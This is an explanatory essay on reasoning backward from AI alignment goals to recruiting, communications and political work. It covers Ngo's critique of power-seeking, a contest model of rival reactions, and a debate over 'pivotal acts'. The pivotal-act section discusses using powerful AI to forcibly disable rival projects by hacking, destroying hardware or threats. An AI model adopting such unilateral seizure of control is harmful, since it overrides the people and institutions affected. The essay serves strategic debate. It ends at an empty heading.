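# Reasoning backward from alignment goals to recruiting, communications and political work, and how other people's reactions change the result

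## What does it mean to reason backward from an alignment goal?

Backchaining, or backward chaining, means planning backward from a desired outcome by repeatedly asking what would have to happen just before it, until the planner reaches something they can do now. It is common among people who work on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend, including when the systems are more capable than people. Someone who wants alignment to succeed may conclude that it needs more researchers, a worried public or sympathetic officials, and so take up recruiting, communications or political work. Richard Ngo, a former DeepMind and OpenAI researcher, argued in 2026 that backward reasoning becomes especially unreliable when it leads to this kind of supporting work, because the steps then depend on other people, who have their own aims and react to what the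 planner does. Others in the field think alignment has little chance without such work.

### Theories of change

In *Theory of Change* (2010), the programmer and activist Aaron Swartz explained backward planning with the example of shrinking the US defence budget. People who want a smaller budget usually begin with what they already know how to do, so a blogger writes a blog post and an academic publishes papers. Swartz called this a "theory of action". A theory of change works backward from the goal to the planner, and at every stage Swartz asked how, concretely, to achieve that step.

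The budget shrinks when Congress passes a smaller one, which happens when majorities in both houses vote for it and the president signs it. A politician might vote for it out of conviction, to get re-elected, or under pressure from peers, and each motive calls for a different campaign. Swartz started with conviction and asked who could convince Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House. If a stranger stopped her in a hallway, she would smile and nod but not listen. The planner therefore has to find the people she trusts, work out what would persuade them, and get them to persuade her. Someone still has to write a measure, introduce it and collect the votes.

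Nonprofits use the phrase "theory of change" for a written chain of causes from an activity to its intended outcome. In an earlier essay, *A Theory of Change* (2008), Swartz complained that most campaigns have only the first and last steps. Campaigners against global warming, for example, know that they can start with a letter to the local paper and that they want a switch to alternative energy, but they seem to expect that "some kind of miracle will happen" in between.

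Swartz also applied the method to writing a bestseller. In the comments, a reader named Seth Finkelstein objected that a planner may work all the way back and reach a step that they cannot do, that nobody knows how to do, or that is very risky to try. The objection has some force against Swartz's own examples, neither of which he works all the way back in the essay. He stops the defence chain at finding out whom politicians trust, remarking that one could go on for a while. Still, a planner who finds no workable step at the end of the chain has learned something that the blogger with a theory of action would have missed.

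### The chains people build in AI safety

The AI safety community is a loose network of researchers, funders, organisers and advocates who work to prevent catastrophe from AI. The researchers work at universities, at nonprofits such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, and at frontier companies, which build the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Much of the money has come from one foundation, Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving. Organisers run courses and fellowships for newcomers. BlueDot Impact, for example, teaches civil servants about AI risk. Advocates address the public or work on legislation. The community has no membership list and nobody who can decide on its behalf, and its members disagree on much, including whether some of the others are doing harm. Even so, they sometimes speak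 as if they shared a strategy. For example, *Have we already lost?* (2026), a member's post assessing the state of the field, begins with "the plan" as its author understood it in 2024.

A full chain for recruiting might run like this:

1. AI goes well because alignment research succeeds in time.
2. Alignment research succeeds because more able people do it.
3. More able people do it because someone recruits them.
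4. Recruiters succeed because the field has prestige.

The chain ends with a task for today, such as winning endorsements from famous scientists or giving grants to well-known universities. Each "because" in the chain is a causal claim that one could doubt separately. For example, extra researchers help only if they work on problems that matter, and prestige attracts people who want prestige as well as people who want to solve the problem.

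For communications, one chain starts from the belief that avoiding disaster takes international coordination. Coordination needs politicians, politicians give some weight to what the public wants, and people are more likely to support a cause the more they hear about it. So the planner talks about extinction risk with friends and family, who are part of the public. Chains for political work tend to be shorter and to depend on a few particular people: AI goes well because governments make good decisions at a dangerous moment, they do so because officials understand the risk, and officials understand it because someone briefed them or helped the right candidate into office. In all these chains, the planner's side at some point gains people, attention or influence, a tendency Ngo calls structural power-seeking whatever the motive.

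Raymond Arnold, who helps run the discussion forum LessWrong and goes by Raemon online, has published a fairly detailed plan of this kind. In the outcome Raemon reasons back from, the world agrees to a "halfhearted" pause or slowdown in AI development, which gives researchers at least a few years. They find a way to do a great deal of alignment work very fast in that time, and powerful people communicate with each other well enough to make some delicate, high-stakes decisions about how to deploy increasingly advanced AI. Working backward from this outcome, Raemon arrives at a plan to spend two years mostly on "waking up humanity", with some time left for maintaining infrastructure and for longer-term projects.

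The plan is less linear than that summary suggests, because Raemon also considers other futures. In one, there is no pause, and the research has to go even faster. In another, a pause lasts decades, and the strain would fall on international institutions instead. In a third, nobody ever fully solves alignment, and people have to live among many partly aligned systems. Raemon also weighed "waking up humanity" against the slower project of making civilisation saner in general, and called direct persuasion about the risk "very fraught" but more likely to work in time.

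One reader accepted the case for persuasion but disputed what should come after it. The reader argued that once somebody has solved alignment, it matters enormously who controls the result, because a cruel ruler with obedient superhuman AI could be worse than extinction. Good institutions would therefore have to come before alignment research, or at least before it succeeds. Raemon granted that this might deserve more weight. Two people can thus agree on the next step but disagree about later ones, and they will want to use the slowdown for different things when it arrives.

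Writing the chain down can change what a person does. *You should think about what needs to go right* (2026) works from a picture of a good future to the main threats to it, then to developments that would counter those threats, and finally to concrete actions. Its author reported being excited by very different research agendas afterwards. Defensive acceleration, the effort to speed up protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones, gained the most appeal.

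### Ngo's objection

Ngo's remark about backchaining is a single sentence in the opening post of a retrospective on the alignment field, and it depends on an argument about science. In Ngo's view, alignment researchers are attempting something odd, because they want their work to have predictably good effects on an enormous historical transition that mostly hasn't happened yet. The reason to think this is possible is that a few scientific theories, such as Newton's mechanics, have held far beyond the cases that inspired them. Research that aims at new concepts of that depth might carry over to systems much more capable than today's. Research that improves existing systems bit by bit has no such record, so most of its effect will come through indirect consequences that the researchers did not foresee or preferred not to think about.

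Ngo writes that the problem gets worse when people reason backward from alignment research going well to justify recruiting, communications or political manoeuvring, because this brings in "complicated (and often adversarial) multi-agent dynamics". The result now depends on many parties who respond to one another, some of whom want to defeat or exploit the plan. While a researcher corrects a wrong theory, the world it describes stays the same, but a campaigner correcting a wrong theory of what officials want may find that the officials and their opponents have changed position in the meantime.

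Ngo still accepts backward planning in some cases. Ngo thinks it is reliably good to promote agent foundations, the mostly mathematical study of what agents, goals and reasoning are. The one AI governance outcome Ngo names as dependable enough to plan backward from is justified trust between key actors, such as rival AI companies or the United States and China. Ngo does not include a pause in AI development, which Ngo thinks could be extremely good but could also easily take a very bad form.

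Ngo planned the retrospective as five posts. The first covers the early thinkers and their courtship of prestigious supporters. In the second, Ngo's *What just happened?* (2026), the subject is how researchers whose stated plan was to advance alignment faster than capabilities (what AI systems are able to do) ended up contributing heavily to capabilities. The third deals with attempts to win over academic machine learning and the fourth with the fear that kept people from criticising powerful companies. The last looks at strategies that Ngo expects to repeat the old mistakes. There are four main ones:

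- trying to get the US government to take highly general AI much more seriously
- doing "alignment research" that closely resembles capabilities research
- trusting Anthropic too much, as people once trusted OpenAI
- giving up clear thinking about politics in order to conform

*Did the alignment community underestimate its power* (2026), a reply to the series, sympathises with the second and fourth of these and rejects the first. It mentions xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, as an example of a company that shows little interest in safety. Voluntary promises among more careful firms don't restrain such a company, and government action is one of the few things that might. The reply grants that excessive trust in Anthropic could be a mistake if there were a different plan, but it doesn't find one. This is the kind of backward reasoning Ngo distrusts, but it is hard to dismiss. If the goal requires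 xAI to stop, somebody with power over xAI has to act, however unpredictable governments are.

Readers have also criticized the scientific part of the argument. One doubted that fundamental understanding has been reliably good for humanity, and contrasted atomic physics with penicillin, paper and the printing press, which owed more to tinkering. Others asked why deep insights into intelligence would help alignment more than capabilities. Ngo conceded that the argument had not yet resolved this. Ngo has a stake in the answer as a researcher in agent foundations, but was fairly dismissive of the subject for the first five years in the field.

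The remark about supporting work could still be right despite all of this. Even if engineering on existing models turned out to be an excellent way to do alignment, the success of a plan to recruit engineers would still depend on the engineers' own ambitions and on what rival employers offered them.

### Chess, wars and software

Backchaining has known limits outside AI too, and chess is the usual example. Players gather general advantages in the opening and middle of the game, such as more pieces or a safer king, and start to plan for particular endings once few pieces remain. They don't begin by choosing a specific checkmate, such as a king-and-rook mate on the left edge of the board, and working backward from it, because the game has too many possible endings and too many positions that could come just before each one.

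Even so, a beginner who knows what checkmate looks like will play better than one who doesn't. A player who knows that a king and two knights cannot force mate against a lone king will avoid trading down to them. Players who study how games end learn which advantages are worth having, even when they can't work out the moves that lead there.

How useful it is to reason backward depends on how many branches lead back from the goal. When the list of possible routes to a goal is short and nearly complete, a planner can examine each one. Searching from both ends can also save a lot of work. Suppose a puzzle takes six moves to solve, with ten options at every move in either direction. Searching forward from the start may require checking a million sequences. Two three-move searches that meet in the middle, one from the start and one from the goal, require checking only about two thousand in total.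 But this works only if the planner can say what the last moves before the goal would be, which is much harder for a goal as vague as "AI goes well" than for a puzzle with a defined end position.

Imperial Japan is the standard historical warning about reasoning backward from a goal. Its naval planners expected a war with the United States to end in one decisive fleet battle, as the war with Russia effectively had at Tsushima in 1905, and they worked back from that battle to decide what kinds of ships to build. Japan used its submarines mainly to wear down enemy warships before the battle, mostly neglected American supply shipping, and protected its own merchant ships poorly. The Americans had held similar ideas, but after their losses at Pearl Harbor they switched to taking islands one after another, gaining advantages with each step.

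The case is weaker evidence against backward planning than it looks. American industry could outbuild Japan's under almost any strategy Japan chose, and a decisive battle may have been Japan's only real chance. The first stage of the backward reasoning also produced a short, reasonable list of ways to keep Western powers from breaking up Japan's empire: diplomacy, deterrence, strength on land or control of the sea. The planners went wrong later, when they settled on one version of control of the sea and stopped asking how else they might lose.

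The Vietnam War is a case on the other side. The Tet Offensive of 1968 was a military defeat for North Vietnam, and a commander who only gathered advantages would have advised against it. But it helped turn the American public against the war, which was one of the few ways left for the North to win. If American planners had reasoned backward from their own defeat, they might have seen the danger.

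A workable compromise is to plan at several levels of detail. A founder who wants to sell a software company one day may need to release a new version this year, which means fixing a certain bug this week, which means adding some lines to a log file this afternoon. The founder does not plan next year's bug fixes. Only the nearest step is exact, so a surprise in the middle requires little replanning. Raemon's plan has roughly this form.

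However, gathering general advantage is harder to recommend in AI safety than in chess. In AI safety, it means gaining money, staff, reputation and access to powerful people. A campaign that works forward, without a particular goal in mind, still has to get these from other people, who may wonder what the advantage is for.

Backchaining sounds similar to backward induction in game theory, but backward induction takes the other players' interests into account throughout. The analyst starts with every possible ending of a game, goes back one move, and asks what the player whose turn it is would choose, then repeats the question for each earlier move. A backchainer starts from one favoured ending and asks what other people would need to do for it to come about. The method doesn't require the planner to ask whether those people would want to do it.

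### How the odds multiply

A plan can be unlikely to work even when each step is likely to succeed. Suppose a plan has five steps, and each has an 80% chance of succeeding if the previous one did. The chance that all five succeed is 0.8^5, or about 33%. It would be about 59% if each step had a 90% chance, and about 11% if there were ten steps at 80%.

Each step's probability is estimated as if the earlier steps have succeeded, so multiplying the probabilities does not assume that the steps are independent. Planners who forget this can make a good plan look hopeless. For example, a government that has already agreed to slow down AI is much more likely to pay for inspections than the same government is today, so the estimate for inspections has to assume that the agreement is in place.

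Having alternative routes to a goal raises the odds of reaching it. Two separate five-step plans, each with a 33% chance of success, give about a 55% chance that at least one succeeds. If both depend on the same final step, such as alignment research succeeding, the chance falls to about 52%, and it falls further if they share more steps. Google's April 2025 safety plan uses alternative routes to some extent. It aims to train models that do not pursue harmful goals, and separately to limit the damage if that training fails.

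All these calculations assume that a failed plan leaves things as they were, which is often too optimistic for supporting work. Suppose, with invented figures, that success is worth 1, the world without the plan is worth 0, and the plan has a 33% chance of success. If failure changes nothing, the plan is worth about 0.33, and is worth trying if it takes few resources. But if half of the failures do as much harm as success would have done good, the expected harm is about 0.34 (half of 67%), and the plan is worth slightly less than nothing. A long shot that seems reasonable can therefore be a bad idea even if only some of its failures do harm.

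Causing harm also has more lasting effects than simply failing. If nobody comes to a recruiting event, the organisers lose an evening and can try something else. If the event draws talented people into AI and they go on to build more capable systems, the organisers have made their goal harder to reach, both for themselves and for everyone else who shares it. The recruiting step succeeded in that second case, so raising its estimated chance of success from 80% to 95% would not remove the harm. Ngo uses the word "pessimization" for the tendency to produce the opposite of one's stated goal, and argues that people who show it cannot be trusted with great power.

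The best defence of backchaining concedes that a detailed story about how today's work leads to a good future is almost certainly wrong as a forecast, because every added detail makes it less probable. The story is still useful as a test, because if a person cannot describe even one concrete way in which the work would help, that is a very bad sign about the work. For example, someone who tests AI models for the ability to help make biological weapons might expect the tests to reveal a danger, and the company that built the model to take the result seriously and delay the release or add protections. Writing this story down makes it easy to see that the doubtful part is whether the company would really delay. Someone considering the job has a reason to take it if they think the company would, and should probably look elsewhere if they don't. The test cannot show that the work is the best available.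 Talking to one's family about extinction risk passes it, and several more effective things might too.

Some researchers prefer to reason backward from failure. They write out how AI leads to disaster and look for the easiest step to prevent. If a disaster needs five things to go wrong, preventing any one of them stops it. But this helps only if the story includes the real cause. To someone who expects disaster by default, ruling out one story is like checking ten lines of a thousand-line program and finding no bug, because most of the possible causes are still unchecked.

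A story written to pass the test can still leave out most of what other people might do. The chain through friends and family depends on a friend becoming concerned and telling a politician. But the same conversation might instead convince the friend that AI is about to become immensely powerful and that now is a good time to buy shares in it.

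## How do other people's reactions change what a plan achieves?

A friend who hears about extinction risk from a planner and then buys shares in AI companies has understood much of what the planner said, but used it for their own purpose. Technical steps don't fail in this way, because the strength of an alloy doesn't depend on whether anyone plans to build with it.

People who notice a plan guess at the motives behind it, mostly from what they can see, such as who got a job or a grant. Some of them copy it. In *What just happened?* Ngo warns alignment researchers that others will imitate them, either because they trust the researchers' judgement or because someone has now made the behaviour acceptable. A well-known researcher who joins a frontier company to reduce harm from the inside may therefore lead others to join, including some who will do little to reduce it. Ngo compares judging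 such choices by their marginal effect to timing a stock market bubble. Both are hard because other people's decisions are entangled with one's own.

Other people may respond to a plan by competing. A reader of *What just happened?* used this to explain why a community that wanted to advance alignment ended up advancing capabilities. The reader argued that drawing attention to the importance of AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of the thinking people do) leads some listeners to race to build it, either because they never accept that it is dangerous or because they decide that the safest course is to win and use the resulting influence. The reader suspected that the founders of AI companies are a mixture of the two, and that no available route would have turned out much better. Another reader considered Anthropic's participation in the race a gain, because Anthropic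 worries about AI takeover and would probably support a pause, while another company in its place might not.

People also react only to what they can see, so restraint is a poor way to earn trust. Jan Kulveit, who leads a small research group on systems made of many agents, described a retreat in early 2023 at which the group discussed why language models were bad at long tasks and how to fix that, for example by giving them space to write out their thoughts. The ideas looked like easy ways to advance capabilities, so the group published nothing about them and went back to theory. It then had trouble keeping staff and raising money. Kulveit thought the group got "~zero credit for steps not taken" and would probably have grown if it had published.

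### Why AI safety can look like a bid for power

Ngo set out what such reactions mean for the AI safety community as a whole in *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (2024). The first of its three claims is that the community is structurally power-seeking, meaning that it tends to act in ways that significantly increase its power. Members raise a lot of money, seek influence in governments and companies, and try to control how developers shape the values of AI systems. They favour people who already worry about AI risk for jobs and grants, and they recruit students at universities and even high schools. They also try to stop the release of some research and of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

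Ngo does not call any of this selfish or even mistaken, since nobody gets much done without some power. But outsiders can't easily check a group's motives. A group that wants influence to prevent a catastrophe will often ask for the same meetings as one that just wants influence, and the second group has a good reason to talk about preventing a catastrophe too.

Ngo thinks the community seeks power more than most other advocacy groups do, for three reasons. Its members care unusually strongly about results, and gaining power is an obvious way to get most results. They feel great urgency and responsibility, because many of them expect the rest of the world to act too late. They have also focused on elites who share their motivations, partly because the field is young and its subject is abstract, and partly because its founders started that way. Ngo later added a fourth reason, the community's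 rapid growth.

This comparison is the weakest part of the argument. One commenter asked whether the Sierra Club, the Fabian Society and the Mont Pelerin Society really sought less power, and pointed out that reorganising all of society around ecological sustainability is no less ambitious than getting AI companies to have managers who can see the alignment problem. Ngo answered that the claim was about most groups, not all, and that movements differ in too many ways to be ranked simply. Nobody in the exchange compared budgets, staff or access to officials. But the rest of the argument doesn't need the comparison, because officials who feel that a group is gaining too much influence over them will react whether or not environmentalists once gained more.

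Another commenter thought the problem was mostly clumsiness. In their example, someone who goes to a networking event to find a job in housing policy is seeking influence in a way that people accept, and hardly anyone would call it power-seeking. Ngo agreed about a single event, but argued that others recognise the pattern when someone takes every opportunity to pitch themselves to the most powerful people they can find. Ngo also granted that a skilful individual can often gain influence without arousing suspicion. He thought this was harder for a movement, because it needs to recruit politically skilful people, and they weaken its altruistic, truth-seeking culture. He called the hope of escaping this trade-off by being cleverer "mostly an illusion".

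Outsiders also decide for themselves who belongs to the movement. Oliver Habryka runs Lightcone, the organisation behind LessWrong. He objected that Lightcone tries to build neutral institutions that help people make better decisions, that Open Philanthropy could not fund it, and that some parts of the supposed community were in open conflict with others. Ngo compared this to an Episcopalian telling a Muslim neighbour that Episcopalians and Baptists share no base of power, when the neighbour sees two churches that share members and often want the same laws. Ngo still accepted that Lightcone was among the least power-seeking organisations in the field.

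The second claim is that the world has strong defences against anyone who appears to be gathering power, whatever their reasons. Ngo's examples are criticism of AI developers for not releasing their models, of billionaire philanthropy for centralising funding, and of the alignment project for leaving open "whose values" AI systems would have. Journalists have written about AI safety as a kind of conspiracy, and an accelerationist movement, which wants faster AI progress, has formed around open-source AI. Ngo considers these defences reasonable because people often invent arguments after the fact to justify taking power, so it makes sense to ask who would gain power if even a good argument were accepted. One commenter saw a similar defence in individuals, saying that therapists usually avoid giving direct advice because clients tend to rebel against it.

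These examples show that hostility followed the community's rise, but they don't show that its pursuit of power was the cause. Developers who build products on freely available models have a commercial reason to oppose restrictions on them, even if the group proposing the restrictions doesn't seek power. A commenter made a similar point about environmentalism, arguing that a backlash was largely inevitable because the movement's whole purpose is to make polluters pay for the damage they do, and nobody likes a new cost. The cause matters to campaigners because proposing a rule that somebody else will enforce helps if people object to the community's power, but people who object to the cost will dislike the rule no matter who enforces it.

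Ngo does not recommend always avoiding hostility. The effect of bad publicity is easy to overrate, and trying to avoid it often does more damage than the publicity would have done. But damage to a reputation accumulates. Hostility also encourages people to think in terms of "us vs them", as both sides have done over open-source AI, which makes it harder for them to notice when their opponents are right.

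The third claim is that gathering power becomes more of a gamble over time. People who took AI seriously early invested money, time and social connections in it, and these investments will bring them much more power if AI becomes as important as they expect. But as everyone else comes to expect the same thing, struggles over who controls AI grow and attract people who are extremely good at winning them. In 2024 Ngo thought there had been relatively few such struggles because most people did not yet see control over AI as an important type of power.

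Ngo suggested doing more work that people accept as legitimate, such as informing the public or designing safeguards that stop anyone from gaining too much power. Ngo also suggested caring less about whether decision-makers already worry about AI and more about whether they are competent, because competent people will start to worry on their own as the technology advances.

In a later addition to the essay, which he thought might be the most important part in practice, Ngo warns against believing that it is one's job to "ensure" that things go well. Someone who believes this has to worry about everyone who could spoil the plan, and is likely to try to control them. The attempt backfires and makes success look less certain, so they seek more control, which backfires again. For example, an organiser who must ensure that a safety bill passes might place a sympathetic adviser in a doubtful senator's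 office. A newspaper reports it, two more senators become doubtful, and the organiser now sees a need for advisers in their offices too.

Ngo thinks this attitude suits nobody except perhaps the president of the United States, and that everyone else should try to make contributions that improve the odds if the wider world cooperates. Ngo also thinks AI safety can work this way because more people will become worried enough to join as AI grows more capable.

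### When a rival replies

A simple economic model, the Tullock contest, illustrates how much a rival's reaction can reduce what a plan achieves. Two sides spend effort to win a prize, and each side's chance of winning is its share of the total effort. If a campaign spends x and its rival spends y, the campaign wins with probability x/(x + y).

Suppose winning is worth 100 to the rival, in the same units as effort. The rival chooses its effort y to maximize its expected prize minus its effort, 100y/(x + y) − y. It gains from adding effort until one more unit raises its expected prize by only one unit, which happens when 100x/(x + y)² = 1. Solving for y gives the rival's best reply, y = √(100x) − x. Total effort is then √(100x), so the campaign's chance of winning is x/√(100x), or √(x/100).

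If the campaign puts in 1 unit of effort and the rival responds with 9, the campaign has a 10% chance. A planner who assumes the rival will stay at 9 expects that raising the campaign's effort to 4 would increase its chance to 4/13, or about 31%. But the rival does better by raising its own effort to 16, which leaves the campaign with a chance of 4/20, or 20%. The campaign gains 10 percentage points, about half of what the planner expected.

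| Campaign spends | Rival's best reply | Campaign's chance | Chance if the rival had stayed at 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 10% | 10% |
| 4 | 16 | 20% | 31% |
| 25 | 25 | 50% | 74% |
| 64 | 16 | 80% | 88% |

The same move can also make things worse. Suppose the rival has not been paying attention and both sides have been spending 1, so their chances are equal. If the campaign raises its spending to 4 and the rival doesn't notice, the campaign's chance rises from 50% to 80%. If the rival notices and responds, the campaign's chance falls to 20%, and it would have to spend 25 to get back to even odds.

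Once the campaign spends more than 25, the rival does best to spend less and less in reply, because the prize is no longer worth fighting so hard for. At 100 the rival gives up. Moderate increases in effort therefore provoke the rival, while very large ones discourage it. A weak side in such a contest may be tempted either to stay too small for anyone to notice or to find something so powerful that nobody can answer it.

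Ngo's third claim corresponds to a bigger prize for the rival. If winning is worth 400 to the rival, the campaign's chance of winning halves to √(x/400). If the campaign still spends 4, its chance falls from 20% to 10% only because its opponent has realised how much is at stake.

The model is crude, and some of what it omits would help the campaign. Real disputes have more than two sides, and some people who notice a campaign will join it. If the move to 4 also attracts allies who contribute 12, the campaign's side spends 16, the rival replies with 24, and the chance of success is 40%. That is twice the chance the campaign would have alone, but still lower than the 50% it had while its rival wasn't paying attention. The move would improve on that 50% only if the allies contributed more than 21.

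The model also leaves out persuasion, because the two sides fight over a fixed prize. In reality, an official who learns about a danger may change their goals, and the staff of a rival company lose as much as anyone else if an AI system escapes human control. The rival in the model reacts only to effort, while the people Ngo describes react to signs that someone is gathering power. A public lecture and a private dinner with a minister might take equal effort to arrange but provoke very different reactions.

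### Could campaigners avoid the reaction?

Several readers thought Ngo was criticising the wrong people. Ngo worked at OpenAI at the time and added a note saying so only after commenters asked for one. One of them wrote that OpenAI was trying to get far more power than any other company ever had, and that much of what Ngo called power-seeking was people trying to stop it. Ngo agreed that the companies are strongly power-seeking and said this is a big reason society distrusts them. But he thought people had already taken it into account.

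The companies' success counts against the claim that the world's defences are strong. Many people distrust them, yet AI investment accounted for 39% of US economic growth in the first nine months of 2025, a figure Ngo cites in *What just happened?*. Distrust probably harms the companies less than it would harm a movement that asks officials to rely on its judgement and good faith, because the companies sell products that people want and can pay for lobbyists and lawyers. *Pragmatisation the way forward*, a 2026 reply to Ngo, calls technical AI safety politically naive. It argues that the field should work with money and power, because better community norms won't protect it from investment on this scale.

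Another objection is that some outsiders can't be persuaded in time, so somebody has to replace them. Ngo's advice to look for competent decision-makers assumes that they will respond sensibly once the danger becomes obvious. One commenter expected this to help very little, and thought success would require people in power with a rare combination of qualities, which neither general competence nor wider respect for AI safety would supply. The commenter was still uneasy about this conclusion and wanted every gain in power to come with limits on how its holders could use it. They found it "suspicious and icky" to ask for power now and promise to work out later what to do with it.

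Ngo replied that people who expect disaster tend to overrate strategies for gaining power, which is a predictable bias because human minds so easily produce reasons for seeking power. The commenter answered that the strategy came from the reasons disaster seemed likely, and that any personal bias ran the other way. Knowing whether officials will become worried before AI becomes dangerous would be more useful than examining either person's psychology. If they will, Ngo's patience makes sense. If not, there is a better case for putting worried people in office early, although the friends and successors of the officials they replace will react to that too.

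A later reviewer of *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* accepted its facts but gave it a score of zero because, in the reviewer's view, polarisation will come whatever the community does. The reviewer argued that American voters have sorted themselves into two hostile social camps, so any prominent issue will become partisan unless the country changes its voting system, which AI safety advocates can't make happen. On this view, campaigners need public attention to get laws passed, but that attention turns half the country against them even if they behave modestly.

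In the contest model, a campaign's best move depends on whether the rival will wake up anyway. If it will, staying at 1 gives the campaign a 10% chance and moving to 4 gives it 20%, so it should move. If only the campaign's own move would wake the rival, the campaign should stay at 1 and keep its even odds. Ngo and the reviewer disagree mostly about what wakes the rival, and the political opposition that AI safety has since met fits both accounts. The reviewer's conclusion still seems too strong. Even if a partisan split is inevitable, campaigners may influence how soon it comes and how bitter it is, and a law passed before the split can outlast it.

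### Pivotal acts

A pivotal act is a single action large enough to move humanity off a dangerous path. People usually imagine one group carrying it out with powerful AI. The best-known example is Yudkowsky's "burn all GPUs", which refers to the chips used to train and run AI models. Yudkowsky chose it to convey how drastic such an act would have to be. The idea resembles the contest model's second way out, since a group that can destroy everyone else's chips does not have to win any arguments.

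According to a comment on *What just happened?* by Wei Dai, a longtime participant in these debates, MIRI first planned to have a small team build a self-improving AI with good values, and by 2016 it was moving towards a more limited AI that would perform a pivotal act. Ngo defends the plan by arguing that it at least failed gracefully, because its first step was to solve agent foundations, and researchers who get stuck there have not built anything dangerous.

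In 2022 Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, published two essays against planning for such an act. The first is about how the intention alone affects an organisation, long before it has the technology to act. Critch considers a team that intends to use AGI to shut down every rival project by force, perhaps by hacking their computers, sending tiny robots to destroy their hardware, or threatening them until they stop.

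Such a team has to hire people who can tolerate a hostile attitude to the rest of the world. Those people will find it hard to cooperate with other institutions in good faith, and those institutions will stop wanting to help. The hostility also spreads within the team. As the team grows, its members no longer all know each other, and when a newcomer disagrees with the official view, colleagues wonder whether they can trust that person with the plan. Executives also have reason to worry that an employee who is willing to violate other people's boundaries for the greater good might one day steal the AI on a thumb drive and use it against the company. If the team gets its powerful technology, there will be pressure to use it quickly, before competitors can defend themselves.

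Competitors react long before any attack. Staff change jobs and talk, so other companies find out that this one is prepared to attack them. They fear both the attack and the chance that it will go wrong and hurt everyone, so they hurry to get there first. A plan to end the race therefore speeds it up, even if nobody carries it out.

Governments would also intervene. One commenter on Ngo's essay said that a private group that used AI to stop everyone else would begin with something like terrorism and might soon need to move on to insurrection, because the government would surely try to take the AI away from it. Another commenter replied that it matters a great deal who acts, since asking the US government to stop dangerous projects gives the asker hardly any extra power. Ngo thought that good intentions made little difference to how others would respond, because nobody can verify them. Ngo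 added that MIRI's plan had been too strange to provoke most of the usual defences, though some people did take MIRI for a cult.

Critch also argued that the reasoning behind pivotal acts contains a mistake. Critch more or less accepts its two premises, that unsafe AGI could kill everyone and that if the first group to build safe AGI lets other projects continue, one of them will eventually build unsafe AGI. People conclude that the first group should destroy the other projects' hardware. But Critch argued that the second premise should be about whether the world lets those projects continue, not whether one group does. Before a company reaches AGI, it will probably develop other surprising capabilities. It could demonstrate them to influential outsiders who had not believed in them, and those outsiders could then help regulate the technology. Critch agreed that humanity should have emergency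 tools for shutting down dangerous AI, and objected only to AI companies planning to build them.

The second essay, Critch's *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), describes an alternative, using the example of a worldwide "AI immune system". The internet becomes much more secure, and a network of devices stands ready to use electromagnetic pulses to disable any equipment that seems to be running rogue AI. If one institution imposed this on everybody, it would be a pivotal act. If many states and companies each designed, built or installed a part of it, it would be what Critch calls a pivotal process. Critch considers the process safer because it does not change the whole world at once, and easier because it does not constantly alarm people or require a laboratory full of staff who think like "villains". Critch did not promise that humanity would manage the coordination.

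Yudkowsky replied that the proposal seemed less frightening only because it was vague. He asked who would run the pulse devices and monitor every computer in the world, what would happen to countries that refused monitoring, whether the plan involved killing political leaders with drones, and who would control the drones. He meant "burn all GPUs" to be frank about these things. Other commenters found similar problems in the engineering. One argued that an electromagnetic pulse device would in practice be much like a missile, which raises the questions of what an American system should do when it suspects a rogue AI in China or Russia, and how often it would fire by mistake.

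Yudkowsky is right that the finished system would be about as intimidating as the act it is meant to replace. But Critch's point was mainly about how the world gets there, and a government that agrees to install such devices on its own territory is in a very different position from one whose chips are burned without warning. The right to refuse also makes the process fragile. If a single country refuses and keeps building dangerous AI, the others must either accept the risk or use force, a choice Critch had hoped to avoid.

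Rob Bensinger, then Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, did not object to discussing processes but did not want people to rule out acts. He expected that something fairly sudden and local would be necessary, though perhaps much milder than destroying all GPUs. One possibility was to use AGI to make thousands of very fast software copies of the best human thinkers, who could monitor AI projects around the world and intervene only where necessary. Extra steps and participants would make a plan harder to check for flaws and would slow down the most careful groups when careless ones were already ahead.

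Bensinger also distinguished between being less dangerous oneself and making the world safer. When the US Food and Drug Administration blocked COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic, it reduced the risk that a bad test would harm someone, but the lack of tests did much more harm. Similarly, a company that refuses to consider a pivotal act may be less dangerous itself and still leave the world in more danger. Bensinger especially disliked making the subject disreputable. Even someone who sees only a 10% chance that humanity will need a pivotal act should want people to think it through in advance rather than improvise one at the last minute.

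This argument assumes that discussion carries little risk. Critch's essays give reasons to doubt that, at least inside AI companies, where a serious discussion of how to disable competitors is hard to distinguish from a plan to do it. Critch had met at least a dozen people who seriously advocated such acts and many more who joked about them ambiguously. Scholars who have no AGI of their own can discuss the subject with less risk of frightening anyone.

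Another commenter traced the dispute to different expectations about how change happens. Someone who looks for pivotal acts will overlook a measure with an 80% chance of getting another 20% of AI developers each year to take safety seriously, because it isn't a single decisive event. In a discussion of *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*, a critic challenged readers to name any pivotal act in the past three billion years. Bensinger answered this kind of criticism by arguing that past rates don't matter much if the choice really is between a pivotal act and extinction.

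A commenter on *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* pointed out that the worst human actor might perform the pivotal act. This is another drawback of making such plans respectable, because any group that thinks well of itself, not just the one the advocates had in mind, can use the argument that it is acceptable for one group to seize control for everyone's good.

One reader of Critch's first essay treated the dispute as a matter of degree. A person who could build an aligned superintelligence alone in a basement would need no political ability, and a ruler who controlled the world would need no technical ability. Everyone else needs some of each, and the less they have of one, the more they need of the other. The reader added that a shock such as a pandemic or a startling new AI model can change officials' priorities overnight, though it doesn't make them wiser. Someone who had met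 the regulators, built the vaccine factories and designed the emergency trials before COVID-19 would have found it much easier to get a vaccine approved quickly.

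## How does this reasoning distort the judgement of those who use it?

Nobody knows exactly how officials, rivals or recruits will react to a plan, so planners can imagine reactions that make the plan look good. In *What just happened?*, Ngo argues that this freedom made alignment researchers less rational. The future could go many ways, and the past could have gone many ways if somebody had acted differently. Almost any work therefore does some good in at least one plausible story, and people with something to gain tend to settle on that story.

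### How a convenient story wins

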